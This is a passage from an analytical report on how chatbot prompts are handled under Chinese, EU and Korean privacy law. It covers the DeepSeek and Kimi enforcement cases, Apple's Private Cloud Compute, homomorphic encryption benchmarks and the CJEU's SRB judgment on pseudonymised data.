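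A provider must submit a safety assessment to the authorities when it launches a companion service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how the provider handles training data, and provincial regulators review these assessments every year.

### The notice against Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan

In May 2025 China's National Cybersecurity Information Center named 35 mobile apps that had illegally collected personal data. They included two well-known chatbots, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's Qingyan. According to the OECD incident database entry *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025), the apps collected data that users had not authorised or that was unrelated to the service. The center found the violations between 16 April and 15 May in versions from the Android app store Yingyongbao. The 35 apps were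 not all chatbots, despite the entry's title.

Chinese authorities often publish such lists and give companies a chance to correct the problem. This method is quick and embarrasses the companies, and it works well for faults an inspector can see from outside, such as an app that reads a phone's contacts without needing them. It works much less well for catching training without consent, because nobody can tell by examining an app whether the company later copied the chats into a data set. The authorities ran another app campaign in 2026. Neither effort appears to have led to a published fine for training on prompts without consent.

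### Kimi and the stranger's résumé

In April 2026 a blogger reported that Kimi had sent a user someone else's résumé, with the person's name, telephone number and email address. DoNews' *Kimi*, a technology site's news list about the chatbot, summarises the story in an item dated 21 April. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, said the model had hallucinated, or made up, the details, and gave no further explanation when people doubted this. OECD's *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China* (2026) adds that the details proved authentic and that legal action was under way. An AI system wrote that entry, so it's weak evidence on both points.

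If the details were authentic, Moonshot's explanation is hard to believe. A language model can easily invent a plausible résumé. It is very unlikely to invent a name, a telephone number and an email address that all belong to the same real person. Two other explanations are more plausible, and they raise different legal questions:

- Kimi's software may have mixed up two users' files, much as ChatGPT's did in March 2023. That would be a security failure under Article 51, and Moonshot would have had to report it under Article 57.
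- The model may have memorised the résumé during training. Moonshot would then have to show that it had consent to train on it, or that the person had lawfully made it public.

The person in the résumé would struggle to prove either, since only Moonshot can examine its servers and DoNews reports that the record of the original upload was no longer available. Article 69 of the PIPL helps by requiring a company whose data processing harms someone to pay damages unless it proves it was not at fault. The claimant still has to show that the processing caused the harm.

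GB/T 45654-2025 might not have prevented the incident. The standard requires providers to separate the systems that train models from those that answer users, but it has no test for whether one user's files can reach another user, and it doesn't mention encrypting chat logs. Moonshot AI says in its *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), effective since August, that it strictly complies with the PIPL.

### Duties to watch users and keep logs

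Other Chinese rules require providers to monitor conversations and keep records, which is hard to combine with storing as little as possible.

The standard requires providers to scan what users enter, using keyword lists and classification models, and to suspend users who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy" information. This could mean several such prompts in a row or a certain number in one day. To count them, the provider has to link each prompt to an account. Chinese rules on synthetic content also require providers to verify users' real identities, so the account can be traced to a known person. This makes the claim that a chat log contains only anonymous text even less convincing for a Chinese provider than for providers elsewhere.

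The 2026 rules place extra duties on companion services, which must collect a user's age and details such as a guardian or emergency contact. They must recognise when someone is in danger of suicide or a serious financial loss, intervene, and call the contact. To do this, a service must be able to read its users' messages. This may save lives, but it means that software continuously assesses highly private conversations. The rules also require providers to protect privacy, but do not specify how to do both.

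The Cybersecurity Law also requires providers to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs record how a system operates and any security incidents, so the law doesn't clearly require a company to keep the full text of every prompt. A provider could store the time, the account and the result of the safety check, and delete the text of harmless prompts much sooner. But if a user does something illegal with the service, the 2023 measures require the provider to keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. Cautious companies also have a reason to keep more than the minimum, because a regulator is more likely to complain that a record is missing than that it was kept too long.

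Running the model on the user's own device doesn't avoid all of these duties. Zhang recommended in Legal Daily that companion robots process data locally wherever possible and not upload it to the cloud. But under the standard, an on-device model must still check its output against keyword lists and keep safety logs, which the device must be able to upload when online or let someone export.

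## DeepSeek's handling of prompts abroad

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a start-up based in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention with its new R1 model, and its chatbot app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store. The company stored foreign users' prompts on servers in China. Within weeks, regulators in Europe and South Korea were asking what happened to those prompts, and security researchers were testing the service.

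South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) published the most detailed findings on DeepSeek. It applied Korean law, so its legal conclusions don't carry over to the GDPR, the CCPA or the PIPL, but its factual findings are still useful because they show what the company did with prompts after receiving them.

### What South Korea's regulator found

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025 and suspended downloads a month later, after the PIPC began investigating. The PIPC announced its findings on 24 April. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between the launch and the suspension, without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. The data included details of people's devices, networks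 and apps. Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also received the text of users' prompts.

The PIPC estimated that the transfers affected about 1.5 million users, which is probably too high. The figure seems to come from multiplying DeepSeek's roughly 50,000 daily users by 30 days, which would count a person who used the app every day 30 times.

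DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app's interface. It added that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance and wouldn't use the data for marketing. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), the PIPC replied that these purposes didn't require entire prompts. That seems right, since a company studying why people abandon a menu needs to know what they tap, but doesn't need the medical details in their prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano on 10 April, while existing users could still use the chatbot, so the service evidently didn't depend on those transfers.

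DeepSeek also trained its models on prompts without properly explaining this in its privacy policy. Users couldn't opt out until 17 March, when DeepSeek added the option at the PIPC's urging. The policy also listed typing patterns and rhythms among the data DeepSeek collected, but the company told the PIPC that it had never collected them and had written the clause while still designing the service. Because the policy omitted actual transfers and listed data that DeepSeek apparently never collected, any comparison of chatbots based on their privacy policies calls for caution.

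The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, secure a legal ground for any future transfers abroad and publish its privacy policy in Korean. If DeepSeek accepted within 10 days, the recommendation would have the force of a correction order, and the company would have to report on its progress within 60 days. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) reports that the PIPC planned at least two follow-up inspections. Downloads resumed on 28 April. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, write that the company accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* calls the acceptance partial.

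The deletion covered the transferred prompts, and the published findings don't mention deleting models that DeepSeek had trained on users' chats. The PIPC had gone further that January in a case about the payment app Kakao Pay. It ordered Alipay to erase a scoring model built on data that Kakao Pay had sent without users' consent, according to an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

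Like DeepSeek, other chatbot companies send data to outsiders. In 2026 the research institute IMDEA Networks examined nine AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All nine contacted at least one outside analytics or tracking company, according to MacTechNews' *Studie*, though the amount of data they shared varied considerably.

### An open database and unencrypted traffic

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz searched for DeepSeek computers that anyone could reach over the internet. Within minutes they found a database that required no password and let any visitor run commands from a web browser. One table held more than a million log entries from 6 January onward, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. The researchers limited their queries for ethical reasons,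 and their account doesn't establish whether anyone else had accessed the database before them.

The database lacked authentication, so encrypting its disks would have made no difference. DeepSeek could have encrypted the chat text before logging it and kept the key elsewhere, so that an intruder would have seen only scrambled text. Better still, it could have left the chats out of the logs, since engineers use logs mainly to find faults and seldom need to know what a user asked. Logging chats also makes deletion harder, because a company that erases a chat from a user's history may still have the text in a log.

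NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones and found that it sent some registration and device data unencrypted. iOS normally blocks such connections, but DeepSeek had switched that protection off for the whole app. Anyone able to monitor the network could read this data, and an attacker who controlled part of the network could alter it.

NowSecure's summary lists prompts among the data at risk, but the addresses NowSecure recorded for sending and retrieving chats all begin with "https", which indicates an encrypted connection. Its detailed examples of unencrypted traffic show only device data. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that DeepSeek sent prompts unencrypted.

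Device data can still reveal a lot about who sent a prompt. A phone's name often includes its owner's name. NowSecure describes two people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student, while the other has the latest iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and would interest a spy much more.

NowSecure also found a username and password stored unprotected on the phone, where someone holding the unlocked device might recover them. DeepSeek had also encrypted a user ID with Triple DES, an obsolete method, and had written the key into the app's code, so every downloaded copy contained it. Krebs on Security (2025) explains that an attacker can extract such a key from the app. By the time of the PIPC's announcement, DeepSeek had fixed several of the security flaws that foreign media had reported.

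### Italy's order and Berlin's notice

After a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo, the Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 and gave it 20 days to answer, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR didn't apply to it.

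The Garante found that people who had already registered could still use the website. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists several violations. DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU, its privacy policy was only in English, and the policy didn't specify a legal basis for each use of data. The order also lists storage in China as a breach of Article 32, the GDPR's security rule, in one sentence that doesn't explain what made the storage insecure.

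Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, acted against DeepSeek under the GDPR's rules on international data transfers (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). On 6 May she asked the company to withdraw its apps from Germany, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she announced that it was violating Article 46(1) because it hadn't shown that German users' data had protection in China equivalent to that in the EU. She cited the "extensive access rights" of Chinese authorities and the lack of effective legal remedies for users. DeepSeek had no EU office, which made an order hard to enforce, so she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

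### The GDPR's transfer rules

Under Article 44 of the GDPR, a company may transfer personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only if it meets the conditions of one of the three routes in the articles that follow.

| Route | What it requires | Use for prompts sent to China |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy decision, Article 45 | The European Commission finds that the country protects data adequately | The Commission has made no such decision for China |
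| Appropriate safeguards, Articles 46 and 47 | Usually standard contractual clauses, which the Commission drafts and the sender and recipient sign | Possible only if Chinese law doesn't undermine the clauses |
| Exceptions, Article 49 | For example, explicit consent after a warning about the risks, or necessity for a contract | Unsuitable for routine transfers on a large scale |

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or authority's demand for data is recognised only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, although the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data remain available.

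Standard clauses are a contract between two companies, so they don't bind a government. The Court of Justice addressed this weakness in 2020 in *Schrems II*, a case about Facebook's transfers to the United States. It held that a company using the clauses must check whether the recipient can honour them under local law. If the recipient can't, the company must add enough protection to make up for this or stop the transfer.

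Encryption can fill the gap in protection when the recipient only stores the data and never gets the key. It doesn't help with an ordinary chatbot, which needs readable prompts. In its 2020 recommendations on such measures, the EDPB couldn't think of any technical measure that would work for cloud companies that need readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers.

### When the user sends the data herself

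If the woman in Lyon asks DeepSeek about her sister and the landlord, her prompt goes directly from her phone to DeepSeek's servers in China. This probably isn't a transfer in the legal sense, though most people would call it one.

The GDPR doesn't define the word. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions:

- a controller or processor that is subject to the GDPR for the processing sends the data or makes it available
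- a different controller or processor receives it
- the recipient is in a country outside the European Economic Area

In the EDPB's example, Maria in Italy types her address into the website of a foreign clothing shop that targets European customers. The shop must obey the GDPR, but her disclosure isn't a transfer, because she isn't a controller or processor. The woman in Lyon is in the same position. Her sister's diagnosis doesn't change this, because of the household exemption. If a company in Lyon typed its customers' details into DeepSeek, however, it would be a controller sending data to China, and the transfer rules would apply.

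The distinction has a practical reason. The rules are written for a company in the EU that can assess Chinese law, sign the clauses and stop sending data if the clauses fail, none of which a person with a phone can reasonably do.

Christakis therefore thinks, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, that Berlin's case has questionable foundations. He is probably right about DeepSeek's own servers. But in the EDPB's next example, the shop where Maria orders clothes passes her order to a separate processor outside the European Economic Area, and that second step is a transfer even if both companies are in the same country. Berlin said in its announcement that DeepSeek passed users' data to "Chinese data processors", and the Korean findings show that it had done this with Volcano. Berlin has a reasonable argument about these onward transfers, but it didn't name the processors or specify what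 each received in its announcement. The Korean findings can't fill that gap, because they concern Korean users and DeepSeek had stopped the prompt transfers before Berlin's request in May.

DeepSeek could avoid the transfer rules by keeping prompts on its own machines in Hangzhou, even though Chinese authorities could demand them there just as easily as from a cloud company. The EDPB says a controller must still take foreign government access into account under other provisions, including Article 32, and may have to conclude that processing the data in that country is unlawful. This supports Italy's choice of Article 32, though Italy would need to explain its reasoning much more fully. The maximum fine for breaking Article 32 is also half that for breaking the transfer rules.

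### Where the cases stand

Apple and Google didn't remove the app. According to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, Google had said by August 2025 that it didn't intend to, and Apple hadn't replied to Berlin. They were free to refuse, because a notice under Article 16 only informs a platform of an alleged illegality. Christakis's alternative, summarised in Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, is a binding order under Article 9 of the same law, which a court could review. He would reserve it for companies that have no EU base and refuse to cooperate.

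Italy's order was still in force in January 2026, and neither the Italian nor the Berlin authority appears to have announced a final decision since. The Irish authority has published nothing about its inquiry, which began in January 2025. DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in Vienna in May 2025, after the Greek data protection authority intervened. A representative isn't an establishment, so the one-stop shop still doesn't apply. If DeepSeek opened a real office in the EU, the Garante could lose jurisdiction over the Italian case under the reasoning in the Rome judgment on OpenAI.

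DeepSeek has improved its privacy policy. The December 2025 version states that the company stores data in China. It also gives Europeans a right to opt out of having their data used for training. But Christakis points out that the policy doesn't offer them storage in Europe or explain when Chinese authorities can see their data.

Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's quicker cooperation in South Korea partly to the PIPC's reputation for tough enforcement. The Korean demands were also easier to meet. DeepSeek could add an opt-out, translate its policy and stop sending prompts to Volcano within weeks. But it can't change the Chinese state's powers, and it would have to rebuild part of its service to move European users' data out of China.

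Europeans can use DeepSeek's models without sending prompts to the company, because it has released R1 and other models for anyone to download and run. An organisation can install one on its own servers, which keeps prompts in-house, or use a copy hosted by a cloud provider such as Microsoft, which it must then trust with the prompts.

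## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the duty to encrypt

In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a system that runs large AI models on Apple's servers without letting anyone at Apple read what users send. Most other providers can read their users' prompts and promise to restrict who does. The GDPR requires security that suits the risk, so a working alternative raises the question of whether those promises are still enough.

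### Encryption in Articles 32 to 34

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to take appropriate security measures, such as encryption. Under the original text, reproduced in *Article 32 Security of processing*, a company deciding what is appropriate must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people.

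"State of the art" generally means the most effective technology that companies can obtain and that has been proven in use. The standard is higher than common industry practice but lower than the latest laboratory research, and it rises over time. Every major cloud service now offers disk encryption at little or no extra cost, so a chatbot company could hardly justify storing its logs without it. Whether a company must adopt more expensive measures depends on the risk, so security that is sufficient for a recipe chatbot might not be sufficient for a therapy chatbot.

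The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 on a case in which hackers had stolen data about more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. A provider that lost its chat logs to hackers would therefore have to explain its choices about encryption.

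Encryption also affects a controller's duties after a data breach. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must notify its supervisory authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected too. Under Article 34(3)(a), the controller doesn't have to tell them if it had made the data unintelligible to anyone without authorised access, for example by encrypting it.

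The exemption covers the theft of an encrypted disk without its key, but usually not an intrusion through the provider's own systems. It would not have covered the plain-text chats that Wiz found in DeepSeek's open database, and it no longer applies if the thieves later obtain the key.

### Why ordinary encryption stops at the server

Encryption in transit and at rest leaves a prompt readable while the model processes it. Messaging services can avoid this exposure with end-to-end encryption because their servers only have to deliver messages.

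*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's original account of the design, describes how a conventional service can leak prompts without malice. A machine that distributes incoming traffic might record thousands of decrypted requests while engineers troubleshoot. An administrator rescuing data from a failing server might also copy users' prompts.

The two main ways to encrypt data in use are trusted execution environments and homomorphic encryption. In a trusted execution environment, the prompt is readable only inside a protected part of the computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. With homomorphic encryption, the prompt is never readable on the server. PCC takes the first approach, but Apple extended the protected area to the whole server.

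### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Suppose the woman in Lyon asks her iPhone to summarise a long email from her sister about the sister's multiple sclerosis. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examined the software on Apple devices and found that they proofread text locally but send an email to PCC when the user asks for a summary. The device makes this choice without telling the user, and the researchers found no setting that keeps everything local.

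The request then goes through six steps:

1. The phone obtains tokens that show it may use the service. Apple signs these tokens in a disguised form, so it can later recognise a token as genuine without knowing which user received it.
2. Apple's load balancer, which does not know who the user is, offers the phone a small group of servers.
3. The phone checks each server's attestation, a statement signed by the server's security chip that contains a digital fingerprint of all the software running on it. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public log, from which Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. If there is no match, the phone sends nothing.
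4. The phone encrypts the email with keys that only those servers can use. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which sees the phone's internet address but not the email. Apple's servers receive the email without the address.
5. One of the servers decrypts the email, and the model reads it in plain text and writes the summary.
6. The server returns the summary and deletes the request.

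Apple also removed general-purpose logging and the tools administrators normally use to log in to a running server and inspect it. Only a fixed set of technical measurements can leave the machine. The server creates new encryption keys for its storage every time it restarts and never saves the old ones, so anything the software failed to delete becomes unreadable.

Finally, Apple publishes the software itself so outsiders can look for hidden storage or other faults. Researchers can run nearly the same software on a Mac. But Apple can wait up to 90 days after a release appears in the log to publish it, so a harmful version could handle requests for almost three months before outsiders could examine it.

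### What users still have to trust

The sister's email is readable in step five, so its privacy depends on Apple's software deleting it in step six. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data. Attestation lets the phone check which program the server is running, but people still have to find out what that program does.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small test system that imitated the checks Apple uses for a feature that authenticates photographs. They wrote two programs that processed photographs and put both on the approved list. For 27 photographs, both passed the same checks and returned identical files. But the second program also kept about 48 kilobytes of training information per photograph, enough for a near-perfect reconstruction of the 64-by-64-pixel image it came from.

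The experiment doesn't show that Apple does anything like this. Husain and Nguyen approved the dishonest program themselves, while Apple would have to enter such a program in a public log and eventually publish it, with a serious risk that a researcher would notice. They did prove that the phone could not detect the program. The protection therefore depends on outsiders studying the software and on how easily they can do so.

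Checking what software runs on Apple's servers is not very easy. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and it does not offer reproducible builds, which would let anyone compile the source and check that the result matches the program on the servers. Researchers have to work from machine code with the function names removed. Apple is not unusual in lacking reproducible builds. *They don't care about this* (2026), which examined 115 projects that use trusted execution environments and interviewed 12 developers, found that such builds were the exception.

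Dittmar and colleagues also found differences between Apple's documentation and how its servers behaved. They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times, and the servers accepted tokens from another device. The published source code checked the signature on one type of token, but the servers did not appear to run that check. None of these flaws exposed a prompt, but they show that reading the published code is not enough to know how the service behaves. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

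Users must also trust the hardware. Over the past decade, academic researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from the trusted execution environments of the main chip makers. Some measured differences in timing or power use, others exploited design flaws, and others tapped the connection between a processor and its memory. Software updates can fix many of these problems. Physical attacks are harder to prevent, and chip makers often exclude them from their security guarantees, even though the company that runs a data centre has physical access to every machine in it. An attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key may be able to make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. InfoQ (2025) reports a concern raised in an online discussion that a manufacturer holding such keys could share them voluntarily or under compulsion.

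Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and a third party observes part of the process. Apple also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over server setup, which it describes on its support pages. Because the load balancer can't identify who sent a request, someone who broke into one server could read a small share of requests but could not easily target a particular user.

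### Other companies' data centres

In June 2026 Apple began to extend PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip, so users must trust several more companies. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a partial remedy, which requires the attestation for components that could leak users' data to rest on at least two independent manufacturers. A single stolen or surrendered key should therefore not be enough to forge it, but Apple still decides which software may run.

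The new arrangement started as a preview, and Apple planned to add the full set of protections gradually over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue to operate alongside Google's and that the companies have not disclosed which of Google's regions are involved. European users would need to know the regions to tell whether their data leaves the European Economic Area.

Google introduced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips inside protected environments (The Hacker News, 2025). Phones connect through servers with AMD processors. These processors encrypt each virtual machine's memory so that the operator cannot read it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design. Early uses on Pixel phones include Magic Cue, which makes suggestions from personal information, and summaries of voice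 recordings (Google, *Private AI Compute*). By contrast, Google keeps chats with the ordinary Gemini chatbot by default.

Meta's Private Processing, launched in 2025, applies similar methods to optional AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta could not have offered summaries through ordinary cloud processing without breaking its promise not to read users' messages.

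Smaller providers can now rent much of this technology. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced an expansion of Google's trusted-hardware services for customers. One new option, still in preview that summer, uses cheaper Nvidia chips than earlier versions.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the server with a readable prompt. A simplified version, too weak for real use, shows how this works.

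A user chooses the secret key 1,009. To encrypt a digit, she adds a random multiple of 10, called noise, and then a random multiple of her key:

- 2 becomes 2 + 20 + (57 × 1,009) = 57,535
- 4 becomes 4 + 10 + (83 × 1,009) = 83,761

She sends the two large numbers to a server, which adds them and gets 141,296. To decrypt this, she divides by 1,009, which leaves a remainder of 36, and takes the last digit, 6, which is 2 + 4. If the server multiplies the numbers instead, it gets 4,819,189,135. The remainder is then 308, and the last digit is 8, which is 2 × 4. The server does both calculations without learning either of the original digits or the answers.

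Each multiplication increases the noise. The first one turned remainders of 22 and 14 into 308. Suppose the server multiplies again, by an encrypted 1 whose remainder is 11. The answer should still be 8, but 308 × 11 is 3,388, which is bigger than the key. Dividing by 1,009 therefore leaves 361, and the user reads 1. Real systems have much larger limits, but the noise eventually approaches those too, and the system must then refresh the encrypted data through a slow operation called bootstrapping.

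A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so it can run on encrypted data. Engineers replace its other operations with formulas that approximate them. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a prompt of the same length almost four times as fast on the same type of chip.

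Both measured only how long the model takes to read a prompt. Writing the answer is slower, because the model has to run again for every token. *Cachemir* (2026) estimates the time per token for Llama-3-8B. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) used a much smaller model from 2019, GPT-2 small. However, its server chose each token under encryption, so the user could go offline until the answer was finished.

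| Work | Model | Nvidia chips | Reading the prompt | Writing each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366.4 seconds | Not measured |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 seconds | Not measured |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds | Not measured |
| *Cachemir*, February 2026 | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | – | About 97 seconds |
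| Kanpak and Unat, October 2026 | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 4,630 seconds | 544 seconds |

The Llama prompts in the first three rows were 128 tokens long, about the length of a paragraph. At *Cachemir*'s speed, a 200-token answer would take more than five hours, compared with a few seconds for the same model without encryption. Kanpak and Unat show that bootstrapping accounts for the time. A single bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds, and each new token needs 1,072 of them even after their optimisations.

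These systems also assume that the server follows the protocol. They stop a curious provider from reading the prompt, but they don't hide its length or prove that the provider ran the model it advertised.

### Whether the law already requires such designs

None of the three laws explicitly requires trusted hardware or homomorphic encryption, and no authority appears to have penalised a provider for computing on readable prompts. California encourages encryption by letting people sue over stolen unencrypted data, and its regulations mention both techniques as possible safeguards. In China, Article 51 of the PIPL and the 2026 rules on AI companions require measures such as encryption, but do not specify that data must stay encrypted while the model processes it.

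Of the three laws, the GDPR is the most likely to lead to a requirement to use trusted hardware, because Article 32 requires security measures that take account of the state of the art. Apple, Google and Meta already use trusted hardware in consumer products, and other companies can rent it, so it is no longer experimental. A regulator could fairly raise this with a provider that had called the hardware impractical.

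Providers have good arguments too. The three companies use these systems mainly for short tasks such as summaries. A general chatbot with saved history, web search and file storage would need extensive rebuilding, and there is little public information about the cost. Trusted hardware also has known weaknesses, so a provider could argue that strict access controls and quick deletion reduce the risk about as much for less money.

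That argument would probably succeed today for a general chatbot. It would be weaker for a service that specialises in therapy or medical advice, where nearly every prompt is sensitive. Such a provider should at least be able to show that it considered trusted hardware and had a reason to reject it. An authority could not call homomorphic encryption an appropriate measure if it made users wait five hours for an answer, although that may change if the speed keeps improving as it did in 2026.

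### What the provider gives up

A provider that adopts Apple's design loses most of its ability to investigate abuse. It can still run an automatic check inside the protected server and refuse a dangerous request, but it can't save the conversation for a human reviewer or notice that someone has split a request for help with a weapon into 20 harmless-looking questions. Apple can limit how many tokens a device receives. Each encrypted request also carries a longer-lived token that would let Apple act against abusers in future, but Dittmar and colleagues report that Apple doesn't yet use it for this. The design would be a bigger problem for Chinese providers, because Chinese rules require them to identify accounts that repeatedly enter prohibited content.

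The provider also cannot train on chats by default. The security firm Trail of Bits noted in *PCC* (2024) that a system that trains on users' data retains something from it, so it can hardly claim to leave no trace. The provider could still ask users to send it particular conversations for training, and advocates of consent want providers to ask.

If a court orders Apple to hand over past prompts, Apple has none to produce. An order to record future prompts would be a greater threat. Apple controls the approved software, so it could write a version that saves prompts, add it to the log, and have every phone accept it. But Apple could not do this secretly for long, and the design makes it difficult to record only one suspect's prompts. With homomorphic encryption, the server could save only encrypted data, and a court would have to get the key from the user.

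### Encrypted prompts as personal data

A provider that encrypts its chat logs and keeps the key can still read them. For that provider, the encrypted logs are at most pseudonymised, because the key is the additional information that makes people identifiable again. The logs remain personal data under the GDPR, so the provider still needs a legal basis, must answer requests for access and deletion, and cannot keep them indefinitely. AB 1008 leads to the same result in California.

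Apple's position is less obvious because its staff cannot use the keys. But its servers decrypt the sister's email and process it with software Apple wrote, for a service Apple designed. In a 2018 case about Facebook pages, the Court of Justice held that joint controllers need not all have access to the personal data. Apple therefore very likely remains responsible for this brief processing and needs a legal basis for it. The design makes some of Apple's other duties much easier, because there is no stored email to disclose, correct or delete.

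Destroying every copy of an encryption key works as a form of deletion, because nobody can then read the data. PCC uses this method each time a server restarts. Its reliability depends on how certain one can be that no copy of the key survives.

The company that runs Apple's relay never has a key to the encrypted email that passes through it. Whether or not that email counts as personal data, the company still handles personal data because it sees each phone's IP address. Similarly, a provider that used homomorphic encryption could not read the prompt, but it would normally know which account had sent it and when.

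## The SRB judgment and the legal tests of anonymity

A company that holds the key to a coded chat log may be able to trace it to a person when no one else can. For years, EU lawyers disagreed about whether such data is personal for everyone or only for those who can identify the person. On 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

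### The shareholders' comments

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 it wrote down the investments of Banco Popular's shareholders and some of its creditors, and Banco Santander took over the Spanish bank. The SRB asked the accounting firm Deloitte whether the shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings, and then invited those shareholders and creditors to comment.

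The shareholders and creditors first had to prove who they were and what they had owned. The SRB then sent each of them a link to a form with seven questions. It received 23,822 comments, most of them duplicates, from 2,855 people and gave each comment a random 33-digit code. In June 2019 it sent Deloitte 1,104 comments about the valuation, without the names but with the codes, which only the SRB could match to people.

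Some of the investors complained that the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed with them in 2020. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023 because the EDPS had not checked whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The CJEU overturned the General Court's judgment. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the CJEU gives "personal data" the same meaning there as in the GDPR.

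The CJEU sent one procedural argument back to the General Court, and the parties then dropped the case. LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the General Court accepted the withdrawal on 19 December 2025. The EDPS still regards the CJEU's judgment as binding.

### A coded chat log in a contractor's hands

Suppose a provider replaces the account names in its chat logs with random codes and sends the logs to a contractor that grades the model's answers. Each of the CJEU's three holdings affects this arrangement.

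**Opinions relate to their author.** The General Court held that the EDPS should have examined the content, purpose and effect of the comments before deciding that they related to the people who wrote them. The CJEU considered this unnecessary for personal opinions, which express a person's thinking and are therefore "necessarily closely linked to that person". A user who tells a chatbot that her boss is incompetent has produced data that relates to both her and her boss, even if she reveals nothing else about herself. In an earlier case, the Court similarly held that an examiner's comments on an exam script related to both the candidate and the examiner. Text that relates to a person is personal data only if someone can also identify that person.

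**Pseudonymised data is not personal for everyone in every case.** The EDPS, supported by the EDPB, argued that it stays personal for everyone as long as the key exists. Otherwise, they feared, a controller could take data outside the law by sending it to a company without the key. The CJEU disagreed. It found that the comments could be non-personal for Deloitte if Deloitte could not undo the pseudonymisation or identify the people who wrote them by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. In response to the fear about evasion, the Court said that if a recipient might pass the data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever the new recipient does with it.

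The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions, because it could resolve the dispute on other grounds. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that the comments were anonymous to Deloitte, let alone that replacing names with codes is generally enough to make data anonymous.

The chat contractor has a weaker case than Deloitte for treating the data it receives as anonymous. The investors answered set questions about a bank, while chatbot users write about their families, jobs and illnesses. The SRB also gave each comment its own code. If the chat provider instead uses one code per account, the contractor can link everything a user has asked in a year, and each chat makes the user easier to recognise.

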